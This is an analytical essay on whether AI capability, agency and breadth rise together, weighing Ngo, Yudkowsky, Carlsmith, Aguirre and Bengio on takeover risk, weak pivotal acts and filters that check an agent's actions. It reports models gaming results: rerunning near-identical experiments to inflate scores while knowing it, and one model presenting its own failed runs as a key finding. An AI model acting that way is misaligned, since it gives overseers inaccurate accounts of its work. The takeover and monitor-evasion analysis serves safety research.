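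These results are evidence against the idea that useful models will be narrow. They also count somewhat against Ngo's weaker hope, because models built to be useful in general have become very good at hacking, a skill on the path to a takeover. gentic.news reports that after testing an earlier model, GPT-5.5, the institute warned that hacking skill was emerging from general improvements in AI, as we would expect from the red-car argument. However, breaking into a network draws heavily on programming, which developers train deliberately and at great expense, so the two skills may be as similar as a red car and a blue one. Skill at persuading or deceiving people could be less closely related to programming. The results also don't show one model excelling at everything, since Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's models broke into Zero Energy. We need benchmarks that test many models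 on many tasks to tell whether a model that improves in one field usually improves in the others.

Ngo can fairly point out that humans ruled the planet before they could prove the Riemann hypothesis, while AI has proved it without ruling anything. One commenter on his ladder anticipated the objection that the order of such achievements may reflect what a species was interested in rather than what it found hard. AI companies have worked hard on famous theorems, and presumably none has told a model to conquer the world. A fair test would compare how soon AI could do each if that were its main purpose, but nobody can safely test how soon it could conquer the world.

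### Could a narrow system have done it?

General models got there first in 2026, but that doesn't show that a narrow system couldn't have done it. A few years earlier, systems built only to prove theorems looked like the natural route. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It combined AlphaZero's method of learning with a language model and wrote its proofs in Lean, which was close to the design Yudkowsky had sketched for Ngo. A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary English, and the companies had less reason to keep developing a system that could only do mathematics.

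General models have practical advantages even for a purely mathematical task. Alpöge could steer Claude by explaining his ideas, but a prover that understands only Lean can't take a hint in English or look up a method in an old paper. Training on human writing gives a model these abilities, and also teaches it a great deal about people. A developer could try to give the hints in formal language instead, but the collaboration would be slower. Nobody knows how much slower, because there has been no commercial reason to find out.

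AlphaFold is still the best evidence that a narrow system can be superhuman at something scientifically important. It had a single well-defined question, many known answers to learn from, and a way to check new ones. Formal mathematics also has well-defined questions and a way to check answers, and a theorem prover can produce its own practice problems, so a narrow system for mathematics remains quite plausible. Nanosystem design has neither a large stock of known answers nor an easy way to check new ones. A developer who wanted a narrow AI for nanosystem design would need a method that no company is using to make its strongest models, and would have to get it working before one of those companies' general models learned nanotechnology too.

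## Do the different strengths rise together in real systems?

Chess engines and thermostats show that a system can be weak in some of the six senses without being weak in all of them. But they are not evidence about the large general models that developers now build, which might gain every strength at once.

### Three reasons for a link

Two strengths might go together because one is impossible without the other. For example, a system can't finish a project of a thousand dependent steps without some way of staying on course throughout. No training method can break a logically necessary link, so a developer has to accept both strengths or neither. Yudkowsky claims few links of this kind. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could write a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5.

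A mind with one strength and not the other may also be possible but hard to produce by training, as Yudkowsky believes about a mind that can drive only red cars. Training and evolution may find different kinds of mind first. Ngo pointed out that human genes carry very little of what a person's parents learned, so each person has to learn about the world afresh. He thought this made people more agentic, and Yudkowsky agreed. Neural networks don't have this bottleneck, because a developer can copy everything a network has learned. If the strengths are linked because of how AIs are trained, researchers might find a way to weaken an AI in only one respect.

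Or the strengths may rise together because developers choose to build them into the same product. A company that sells a coding agent wants it to be clever, to keep working for hours and to need little supervision, so it pays for all three. A careful project could choose not to pay for one of them. It would lose customers, but it might keep the abilities it needed for a pivotal act.

Under all three explanations, models that are strong in one respect will be strong in the others, so a survey of existing models can't distinguish between the explanations. That requires training a model for one strength while holding another back, and measuring how much performance suffers. MONA is a small experiment of this kind, but most of the evidence about large models is correlational.

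### A general factor in test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element *g*, for general intelligence. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a similar general factor in language models' scores on 12 tests. It accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. Its correlation with the tests, called its loading, averaged 0.81 and was highest for a set of mathematics tests, at 0.96. A weaker second factor linked the tests of knowledge and of reading and writing.

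*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues had earlier found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning, rather than a single factor. The three were still correlated, and the correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51.

Newer studies mostly support one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 19 models and five benchmarks of mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge, puts the figure at 90 per cent, with the next component explaining 7 per cent. In people, one factor usually explains 40 to 60 per cent. But the same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04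 between a coding benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge, though some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79). Epoch therefore combines 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses "Claudiness" for the variation that general capability doesn't explain. The name refers to Anthropic's Claude models, which tended to be better at agentic tasks than their general score implied and worse at mathematics and images. A milder version of this pattern persists. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that,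 on the index's scale, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

These correlations look like strong evidence that abilities can't be separated, but progress over time could produce most of them. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks. Suppose that skill at chemistry and skill at translation are unrelated among models of the same generation, and that a second generation, with equally many models, is better at both by *d* standard deviations. Across all the models, the correlation between the two skills is then

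*d*² ÷ (*d*² + 4)

With *d* at 3.3, this comes to about 0.73, even though how well a new model translates doesn't help predict how good it is at chemistry compared with other new models.

Size is one likely cause of the shared progress. Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, so size could account for about half of its variation. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size accounted for a quarter of the variation in the general factor. Developers also add more data and training for every subject when they build a larger model. A developer who enlarges a model in the usual way should therefore expect most test scores to rise together, but the studies don't show what would happen if someone tried to raise only one.

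### Why the factor says little about agency

A factor analysis can only find differences that the tests measure. Most benchmarks measure capability in various subjects by scoring a model's performance on set tasks. None of the five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* can show whether a model has goals of its own, so the 90 per cent figure would be the same whether the most capable models had the strongest goals or none at all.

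Agentic benchmarks don't fill this gap, despite their name. They test whether a model can use tools and complete a long assigned task, and a model could score highly either because it is good at carrying out other people's tasks or because it has ambitions that the task happens to serve. They also largely fail to measure autonomy, since the tester usually decides how much help or approval the model gets.

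Planning horizon is better covered, because Epoch's comparison includes METR's time horizons, which correlate highly with other benchmarks. But Epoch singles out time horizons as a case where the spread of model release dates helps explain the correlation, because current models differ on them.

### Consistent and random errors

Agency, as Ngo defines it, includes coherence, or working as a unit towards one plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied something close to this by asking whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They split a model's error into two parts:

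error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the random part. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all its error comes from variance. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

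The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually sampling at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They adapted the formula to use probabilities for the multiple-choice questions and automatic test results for the software repairs.

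Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more than the median amount of reasoning were much more incoherent than those with less, although about equally accurate. However, asking a model to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

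Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as the models got larger. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become more random, though this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a simple optimizer, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than how to pursue it steadily. The team concludes that future AIs may cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

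### Is an incoherent AI a safer one?

Error-incoherence is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more dependable. Suppose an older model has an error of 40, with 30 from bias and 10 from variance, and a newer one has an error of 10, with 4 from bias and 6 from variance. Incoherence has risen from 25 to 60 per cent, but the newer model is both less erratic and less biased. The protection people get from a hostile AI's unreliability depends on the absolute amount, which fell in this example.

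Difficulty also depends on the model, since a question that is hard for a small model can be easy for a large one. Hägele and colleagues found that errors on easy questions become more coherent as models get larger. Taking over the world is presumably hard for current models, but it could become easy for later ones. The models in the study were from 2025, and time horizons have since grown several-fold.

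Randomness is also often easy to correct. The researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. If the newer model in the example averaged 32 attempts, its variance would drop from 6 to about 0.2 and its incoherence to under 5 per cent. The researchers point out that an AI acting in the world can't usually undo a step and try again. But it can compare many drafts of a plan before it acts, and so can an AI that only writes plans.

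The researchers raise the most serious objection themselves. They believe their tasks involved no meaningful gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a gap exists, they worry that it would eventually cause most of the error, since variance and the other source of bias both shrink as models improve. Yudkowsky worries about exactly this situation, but the experiments mostly measure how models fail when nobody has given them the wrong goal.

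Hägele and colleagues also argue that language models are very unlikely to act as optimizers without considerable effort, because optimizers are a tiny share of the systems a network could implement. Systems that play chess well are also rare, yet training finds them easily. Companies put considerable effort into making models pursue the tasks they receive, so the rarity of optimizers among possible systems isn't very reassuring.

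The study still gives some support to the idea that capability and coherence are distinct, and that coherence may lag on hard tasks. Such a lag would limit both the harm an AI could do on purpose and its usefulness for a pivotal act. However, an industrial accident involving self-replicating nanomachines could be as deadly as a deliberate attack.

### What late 2026 models can and can't do

Forecasting is a good test of understanding that needs little agency, since the forecaster only has to state a probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.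 The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a different set of questions.

Models do much worse when they have to run a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably been trained on the researchers' paper still didn't fully match the method, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation.

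An AI can also do most of the steps in a project and still fail to finish it. In the spring, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) found that its best agent often completed 60 to 70 per cent of the steps in a research project but finished only 3 per cent of projects perfectly. If each step independently had a 65 per cent chance of success, an eight-step project would succeed about 3 per cent of the time.

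Epoch also gave models its own staff's work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

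*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index, so one general factor fails to account for a large difference between them. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 a "jagged" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He thinks it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and that its remaining gaps no longer come from simple errors.

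### Ngo's forecast

Summarising his position on 8 September 2021, Ngo said that AIs will probably be strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower pivotal acts such as alignment research, before they are strongly superhuman at seeking power. He expected these acts to need less agency, by which he meant roughly "large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long timeframes".

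Ngo was broadly right about understanding. Models forecast about as well as professionals, and Claude helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, but models can't reliably finish an ordinary research project. Ngo had also said that mathematics depends much more on pattern recognition than running a company does, since a chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods. The models' strengths and weaknesses in 2026 fit that contrast well. But professional-level forecasting isn't strongly superhuman, and models have become very good at breaking into networks, which is useful for seizing power.

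The part about alignment research looks weaker. This research is open-ended, and doing it requires choosing the right question, noticing when an experiment has gone wrong and keeping a long project on course. Models are currently poor at these things, and a takeover would probably require them too. Models' understanding may therefore be ahead of both their ability to help and their ability to harm. In that case, the lag in agency doesn't create a range in which a system is capable enough for a pivotal act but too weak to be dangerous, because both thresholds depend on the same skills.

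None of these tests measures the motivations in Ngo's definition. Owen and Bye do report, however, that when GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress, both reran nearly identical experiments until luck improved their scores, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Owen and Bye can't tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Because both models made the same mistake in favour of higher scores, it looks more like a consistent tendency to seek them than random error. But two runs are very weak evidence, and wanting a high score is very different from wanting to rule the world.

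In 2021, Ngo also took comfort from the fact that GPT-3 had learned to reason without first learning to act in complex environments through reinforcement learning. He said he would be "significantly less optimistic" in a world where that was impossible. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to produce their best reasoning models, at first largely on problems with checkable answers and increasingly on long tasks with tools. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning was necessary, but the most capable systems now come from training that rewards getting results, and Ngo had hoped that understanding could come without it.

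## Does the debate treat different kinds of weakness as one?

If an AI is dangerous only when it is strong in several ways at once, developers could make it safe by keeping it weak in just one of them. They could then let it be as strong as they liked in the ways a pivotal act requires. In two detailed accounts of AI risk, danger does require a combination of strengths, though the accounts differ on which ones.

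### Dangers that need several strengths at once

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), considers the possibility that AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity. He put the chance of this happening by 2070 at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later. The systems that worry him have three properties:

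- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: its model is good enough to represent what it would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

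A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo plans agentically, but it isn't strategically aware, because it models only the Go board. A language model that just writes a business plan on request isn't an agentic planner, because it doesn't choose its words to promote an objective. Agentic planning doesn't require the ability to act directly, though, so a system that can only answer questions may qualify if it chooses its answers to promote an objective. Agentic planning is therefore closer to Ngo's agency than to autonomy, and a developer can't remove it by taking away a system's tools.

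The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst risks come from AI that has high autonomy, generality and intelligence together, a combination that he says only humans have at present. He proposes strict liability for companies whose systems have all three, which would make them responsible for any harm even without proof of fault. A company could avoid this by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. A personal assistant of limited ability might pass as weak, a self-driving car as narrow, and a highly intelligent general system that could hardly act by itself as passive.

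The two lists don't match. Carlsmith doesn't list breadth, so a system superhuman only at hacking could meet his first condition. Breadth matters mainly for strategic awareness, since a system has to know a fair amount about people to understand what power over them would bring. Aguirre's autonomy covers at least three of the six kinds of strength. He defines it as independence of action but also associates it with planning, agency, self-awareness and the pursuit of self-chosen goals. A coding agent on automatic approval has the independence but, as far as anyone knows, not the self-chosen goals. A court applying his rule to such an agent would have to decide which of the two mattered.

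Both accounts also cover only some of the ways an AI could do great harm. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup. He expects people to notice and contain the damage from systems that don't seek power. That expectation is reasonable for accidents, but less so if somebody uses the system as a weapon. Aguirre thinks regulators should give an AI with expert knowledge of viruses extra scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. Such a system is weak in two of his three respects and could still help someone kill a great many people. So weakness in one respect may prevent an AI takeover without making a system as harmless as Yudkowsky's sponge.

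### A toy model

Invented scores can illustrate what these accounts would imply for a weak pivotal act. Suppose every system has a whole-number score from 0 to 10 for each of capability, agency and breadth. Whether a system could perform the act without being dangerous then depends on which scores make a system dangerous, which scores the act requires, and whether raising one score also raises the others.

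| What makes a system dangerous | What the act needs | Link between the strengths | Is any system both safe and able to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 4 on a single scale of strength | 7 on the same scale | There is only one scale | No |
| Capability, agency and breadth all at 5 or more | Capability 7 | None | Yes, for example 7, 2 and 3 |
| The same | Capability 7 | Capability 7 raises agency and breadth to at least 6 | No |
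| The same | Capability 7, agency 5 and breadth 5 | None | No |

The top row shows the simplest form of the argument against weak pivotal acts, in which the pivotal floor is above the safe ceiling. In the second row, 340 of the 484 possible sets of scores with a capability of at least 7 have agency or breadth below 5, so about 70 per cent of the systems able to perform the act would be safe. That figure is less encouraging than it looks, because training doesn't pick sets of scores at random.

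Only a strong link between the strengths can remove all of this room. If a capability of 7 raised agency to 6 but left breadth at 4, the system would still be safe under this rule. Someone who denies that weak acts exist therefore needs capability to raise both agency and breadth, since a developer needs only one of them to lag. The developer also has to know which one lags and be able to measure it, which is hard for agency.

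The third and fourth rows have the same answer for different reasons. In the third, the obstacle is how AIs acquire their abilities, and a new training method might remove it. In the fourth, the act requires agency and breadth, so any system that can perform it is dangerous regardless of how it was trained, and the developer would have to find a different act.

### Would a pivotal act need the same combination?

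Carlsmith gives reasons to expect both kinds of obstacle. He puts most weight on usefulness, because many tasks people want done seem to require agentic planning and strategic awareness, or at least to go much better with them. Even where a task doesn't require them, the cheapest available method may produce them. He compares this to a world in which the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, so carpenters make flammable tables although no customer wants one. The two properties might also be by-products of training a system hard on something else.

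Agentic planning is most valuable, he writes, in a complex and unfamiliar environment that gives few chances for trial and error, which fairly describes the conditions of a pivotal act. Strategic awareness seems even harder to do without, because stopping all rival projects means exercising power over the people who run them. An AI that planned the whole act would have to understand how to gain and keep such power. People could do that part themselves and ask the AI only for a component, such as a machine design, but this works only if the component is what they were missing.

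There is also good reason to distrust arguments that an AI will need some ability for a task because humans use it. Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record with such arguments. Driving, for example, looked as if it would take a broad understanding of what is going on, but self-driving cars manage with much less. Yudkowsky relied on an argument of this kind in the 2021 dialogue. He pointed out that John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, thought about more than mathematics and science. Von Neumann had political opinions and helped develop the theory of utility. But this shows only that great ability and wide interests went together in one person, whose brain had the same general design as everyone else's.

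Developers might try to avoid the combination by dividing the work among several limited systems. In an example from Carlsmith, a company automates the strategic planning that its chief executive used to do. One system generates plans, a second predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. Together, the four systems pursue higher earnings within the law, although none does so alone. In the toy model, each might score 2 for agency and the whole system 7. A person could do one of the four jobs as a check, but this makes little difference if their work doesn't really constrain the other systems.

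Aguirre recommends composite systems, in which no single part comes close to AGI and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. Because the whole is neither weak nor narrow, he relies on strict human control over it. Ideally, a developer would prove mathematically that people can always shut the system down. He also concedes that greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be especially difficult to build a very capable and general AI that nobody could easily make autonomous. This concession matches the third row of the toy model, and it comes from someone who wants to build useful limited systems.

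The concession weakens his case less than it would weaken the case for weak pivotal acts, because his limited systems don't have to stop anybody. Governments would do that by capping the computing power behind any AI system, initially at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second while it runs, and enforcing the caps partly through security features in the chips. If the caps held, people would have ended the acute risk period themselves, and the remaining AI systems would only need to be useful for medicine, science and business.

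### What "weak" means in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky mentions weak systems or weak acts in several places in "AGI Ruin", and he doesn't always mean the same kind of weakness.

| Point | The AI he considers too weak to help | Closest kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A "very weak system", or one that people use only for a task that seems safe | Every kind, or a limit on what people use it for |
| 7 | One that can't work out what people couldn't work out themselves | Raw capability |
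| 10 | One at a safe level of "intelligence*capability" | Raw capability, combined with the means to affect the world |
| 11 | One whose skills don't extend far beyond its training | Domain breadth |
| 30 | One whose plans people can fully check before anyone acts on them | Autonomy, and capability compared with the checker's |

The ambiguity weakens Point 5 the least. Yudkowsky sometimes replies that a supposedly safe task takes powerful thinking after all, but more often that it won't stop a rival. The more common reply applies to any harmless system, whatever makes it harmless.

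Point 7 is unclear about "power" as well as "weak". Yudkowsky writes that it takes a lot of power to change the world so that no other AGI can appear, and that nothing able to do this is weak enough to be passively safe. "Power" here means the size of an effect, while "weak" describes an AI. A large effect doesn't always require a powerful mind. Someone who types the right code into a dam's control system can flood a valley without being clever. Yudkowsky would answer that finding the code takes cleverness, and he does go on to say that the AI must do things people were nowhere near being able to do. His claim is therefore about raw capability.

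In point 10, Yudkowsky argues that developers can't teach an AI to be safe by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so they have to train it at some lower, passively safe level of "intelligence*capability". He doesn't define either term. He adds that anything substantially smarter than its operators is a threat at any realistic level of capability, and that producing outputs for people to look at is probably enough capability. He therefore seems to use "capability" to mean a system's opportunities to affect the world, rather than how well it thinks.

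If the asterisk stands for multiplication, weakness in one respect protects people only up to a point. Suppose that danger begins when the product reaches 10. A system with an intelligence of 4 is safe with a capability of 2 but dangerous with a capability of 3, and a system with an intelligence of 10 is dangerous with a capability of 1. Only a capability of zero would make every system safe, but that would mean nobody sees the AI's output, which would make it useless. In the toy model, by contrast, a system that scored 10 for both capability and breadth would be safe as long as its agency stayed at 4, which is hard to believe.

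Yudkowsky also limits his claim about outputs to an AGI that is *generally* much smarter than people. He thinks the claim is especially likely to hold if the AGI has trained on vast amounts of internet text and so has some idea of where it came from. Breadth and something close to strategic awareness are therefore both part of the danger, which puts point 10 nearer to Carlsmith's position than its focus on a single product suggests.

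In point 11, Yudkowsky says that "there is no pivotal act this weak", where even a superhuman system can count as weak. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat everyone and still be unable to do anything far from its training. He argues that such a program couldn't build nanotechnology, because a million failed attempts would be too expensive, and couldn't burn all GPUs, because "people will notice" before it gets a thousand tries. This is a good argument about those two tasks, but for pivotal acts in general he again says only that nobody has found one.

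In point 30, Yudkowsky considers an AI that leaves the decision to people. He denies that an AGI could produce any output that people can check and then safely use to save the world, and calls such an output "another form of pivotal weak act which does not exist". He argues that an AI whose plans you can *fully* understand must be much weaker than you in that field, since you couldn't fully understand the plans of an equally clever person who was trying to fool you.

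That standard may be too strict. An auditor can catch an equally clever accountant without foreseeing every effect of the company's transactions, because the auditor knows which figures have to agree. But auditors miss some frauds, and even one miss may be too many when checking a pivotal act. The comparison also assumes that the accountant wants to deceive. An AI's plan could exceed a checker's understanding without containing a deliberate trap, and the checker would then be looking for honest mistakes, which nobody has tried to hide.

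### The case that the argument equivocates

Someone who quotes only the slogan from point 7 can easily equivocate, that is, use one word in two senses as if they were the same. They might argue that a pivotal act takes a strong AI, a passively safe AI is a weak one, and no AI is both strong and weak, so no passively safe AI can perform a pivotal act. But if "strong" means able to work out what people can't, and "weak" means unable to do great harm, then AlphaFold is both strong and weak, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

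Ngo made much the same complaint in the comments under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, where he set out his ladder of tasks. One reader objected that even chess isn't safe, because an arbitrarily powerful optimizer told to beat a grandmaster might seize extra computing power, armour its servers and drug its opponent. Ngo replied that everyone agrees about arbitrarily powerful optimizers. He wanted to know what people could do safely with some AI they can actually build, and especially how agentic the first AI able to do each task would be. He told another reader that a highly agentic and highly intelligent AI would misbehave when given almost any task, so its misbehaviour is "very little evidence" on that question.

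The second reader then tried to restate Ngo's question as a choice between two types of AI. Type A was general, motivated, agentic and intelligent, and it planned and modelled the world. Type B was basic, narrow, dumb, constrained and boxed. Type B combines different kinds of weakness, since "boxed" describes how someone has deployed a system, "narrow" describes its breadth and "dumb" describes its capability. A third reader proposed as a rule of thumb that any AI that people could deliberately use to take over the world is very likely to do so unintentionally. This rule infers what a system will do from what it can do, without considering its goals.

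Ngo's own use of "agency" also varies. His six traits from 2020 mostly concern how a system plans and chooses, while his definition from the dialogue combines large-scale motivations with a long planning horizon. In a comment under Raemon's post, he said that agency is "not far off" having a comparative advantage in tasks like taking over the world. An AI with little agency in that last sense is relatively bad at takeover by definition, so developers can't use the claim that it would be safer to work out how to build one or how to recognise one by its goals.

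### What Yudkowsky can say in reply

The dialogue with Ngo is Yudkowsky's best defence, because he treated the senses of weakness separately there. He compared the village idiot with Einstein to discuss raw capability, and imagined a theorem prover to discuss breadth. He often granted that the weaker system might be possible, or somewhat less dangerous, and then asked what anyone would do with it. When Ngo suggested that an AI without human drives might be nearly as good at recognising patterns and much safer, Yudkowsky gave the same answer as he had about theorem proving. Later he asked more bluntly, "What work are you trying to do, never mind how it gets done?"

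The question is decisive against a proposal that names no act. But towards the end of the second session, Ngo named two acts besides alignment research. An AI might help monitor every potential AGI project, so that the United States and China could work on a joint project without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it might supply arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to make key decision-makers hold back progress.

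Yudkowsky rejected both ideas. He said that governments would never agree to thorough monitoring, and that any weaker version would fail once the know-how had spread. He added that the AI would be doing so little of the work that people might as well start now. This may be right, but it is a judgement about politics that would hold even if the AI were perfectly safe. He said the second idea amounted to superhuman manipulation, just about the worst field in which to try to align an AI.

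That reply does treat different abilities as one. Manipulating a president takes a detailed understanding of people, but a demonstration can convince people because of what it shows. An AI with no talent for persuasion might find a proof that a popular safety method fails, and human researchers could then present it. Nobody knows whether any such result would frighten every important government into a lasting halt. If one would, the AI that found it could be weak at several of the abilities that matter for a takeover. Ngo didn't press the point, because he thought he and Yudkowsky had more to contribute on the nature of intelligence than on geopolitics.

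Yudkowsky also has a deeper defence, which is that he treats the strengths as one on purpose because he believes they have a common source in the search for actions that lead to a chosen result. He therefore expects training for one to bring the others by default, as with red cars and blue cars. Soares drew the consequence in his notes on the second session. He didn't expect systems built from huge numbers of shallow patterns to "either kill or save us", and he thought both would have to wait for systems whose plans are much more coherent. This is the top row of the toy model, offered as a theory of intelligence.

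Yudkowsky explains the link through wasted effort. A system might trade five apples for something on Monday, trade that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swap the oranges for apples one for one. It ends up with two apples instead of five because its parts worked against each other. Training on hard tasks penalizes this kind of waste, so a system that succeeds at them will increasingly behave as if it had a single consistent set of preferences.

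This is a good reason to expect capability and coherence to rise together. But coherence is only one of the six traits on Ngo's list, and a good chess engine has it without having any goals beyond the board. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had never found a way to explain the rest of the idea, and that people would probably need to work through exercises he didn't know how to write. The idea may still be true, but the whole argument depends on a step supported by a theory that no one else can examine.

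The charge of equivocation therefore applies more to the slogan, and to many of the people who repeat it, than to Yudkowsky. He holds that the strengths are very hard to separate with the methods developers will have in time, a claim that someone could disprove by separating them.

### The opposite mistake

Supporters of limited AI can make a similar mistake in the other direction. They show that one system is safe because it lacks some strength, then credit limited AI with the achievements of a second system that has that strength. Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, is a useful test case because it has three intended uses, and its safety carries over to some more than others.

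When Scientist AI helps human scientists understand their data, its usefulness may be limited, but all of it comes from a system without goals. In its second use, Scientist AI checks an agent's actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Suppose it scores 7 for capability, 1 for agency and 8 for breadth, and the agent scores 7, 7 and 8. The pair can do nearly everything the agent can do alone, so it also scores 7, 7 and 8. The filter's low agency is a reason to trust its verdicts, but the pair's safety depends on how often those verdicts are right. If the filter recognises 999 out of every 1,000 catastrophic actions, an agent that tries 500 different ones will get at least one past it about 39 per cent of the time, assuming the filter's errors are independent and nobody shuts the agent down first.

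The third use is to help researchers build a superintelligence more safely. Scientist AI might give excellent and honest advice, but the superintelligence would be a new system, and Scientist AI's lack of goals wouldn't carry over to it.

Bengio and colleagues treat a guarded agent as still having agency, and describe the guardrail as a pragmatic measure in case society builds agentic AGI despite the risks. They are also clearer than most writers about the different ways to weaken an AI. They list narrow knowledge, a limited range of actions and a short planning horizon separately, each with its own effect. But they describe narrowing an AI's knowledge as a way to reduce its cognitive ability, and a chess engine's narrow knowledge doesn't make it worse at chess.

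It would be a mistake to present Scientist AI as the weak system in a weak pivotal act if the agent it supervises carries out the act. To avoid this, a developer would have to assess the whole arrangement that would stop the rival projects, including every tool, copy and supervised agent, and identify which weakness it still has, because a supervised agent might have none.
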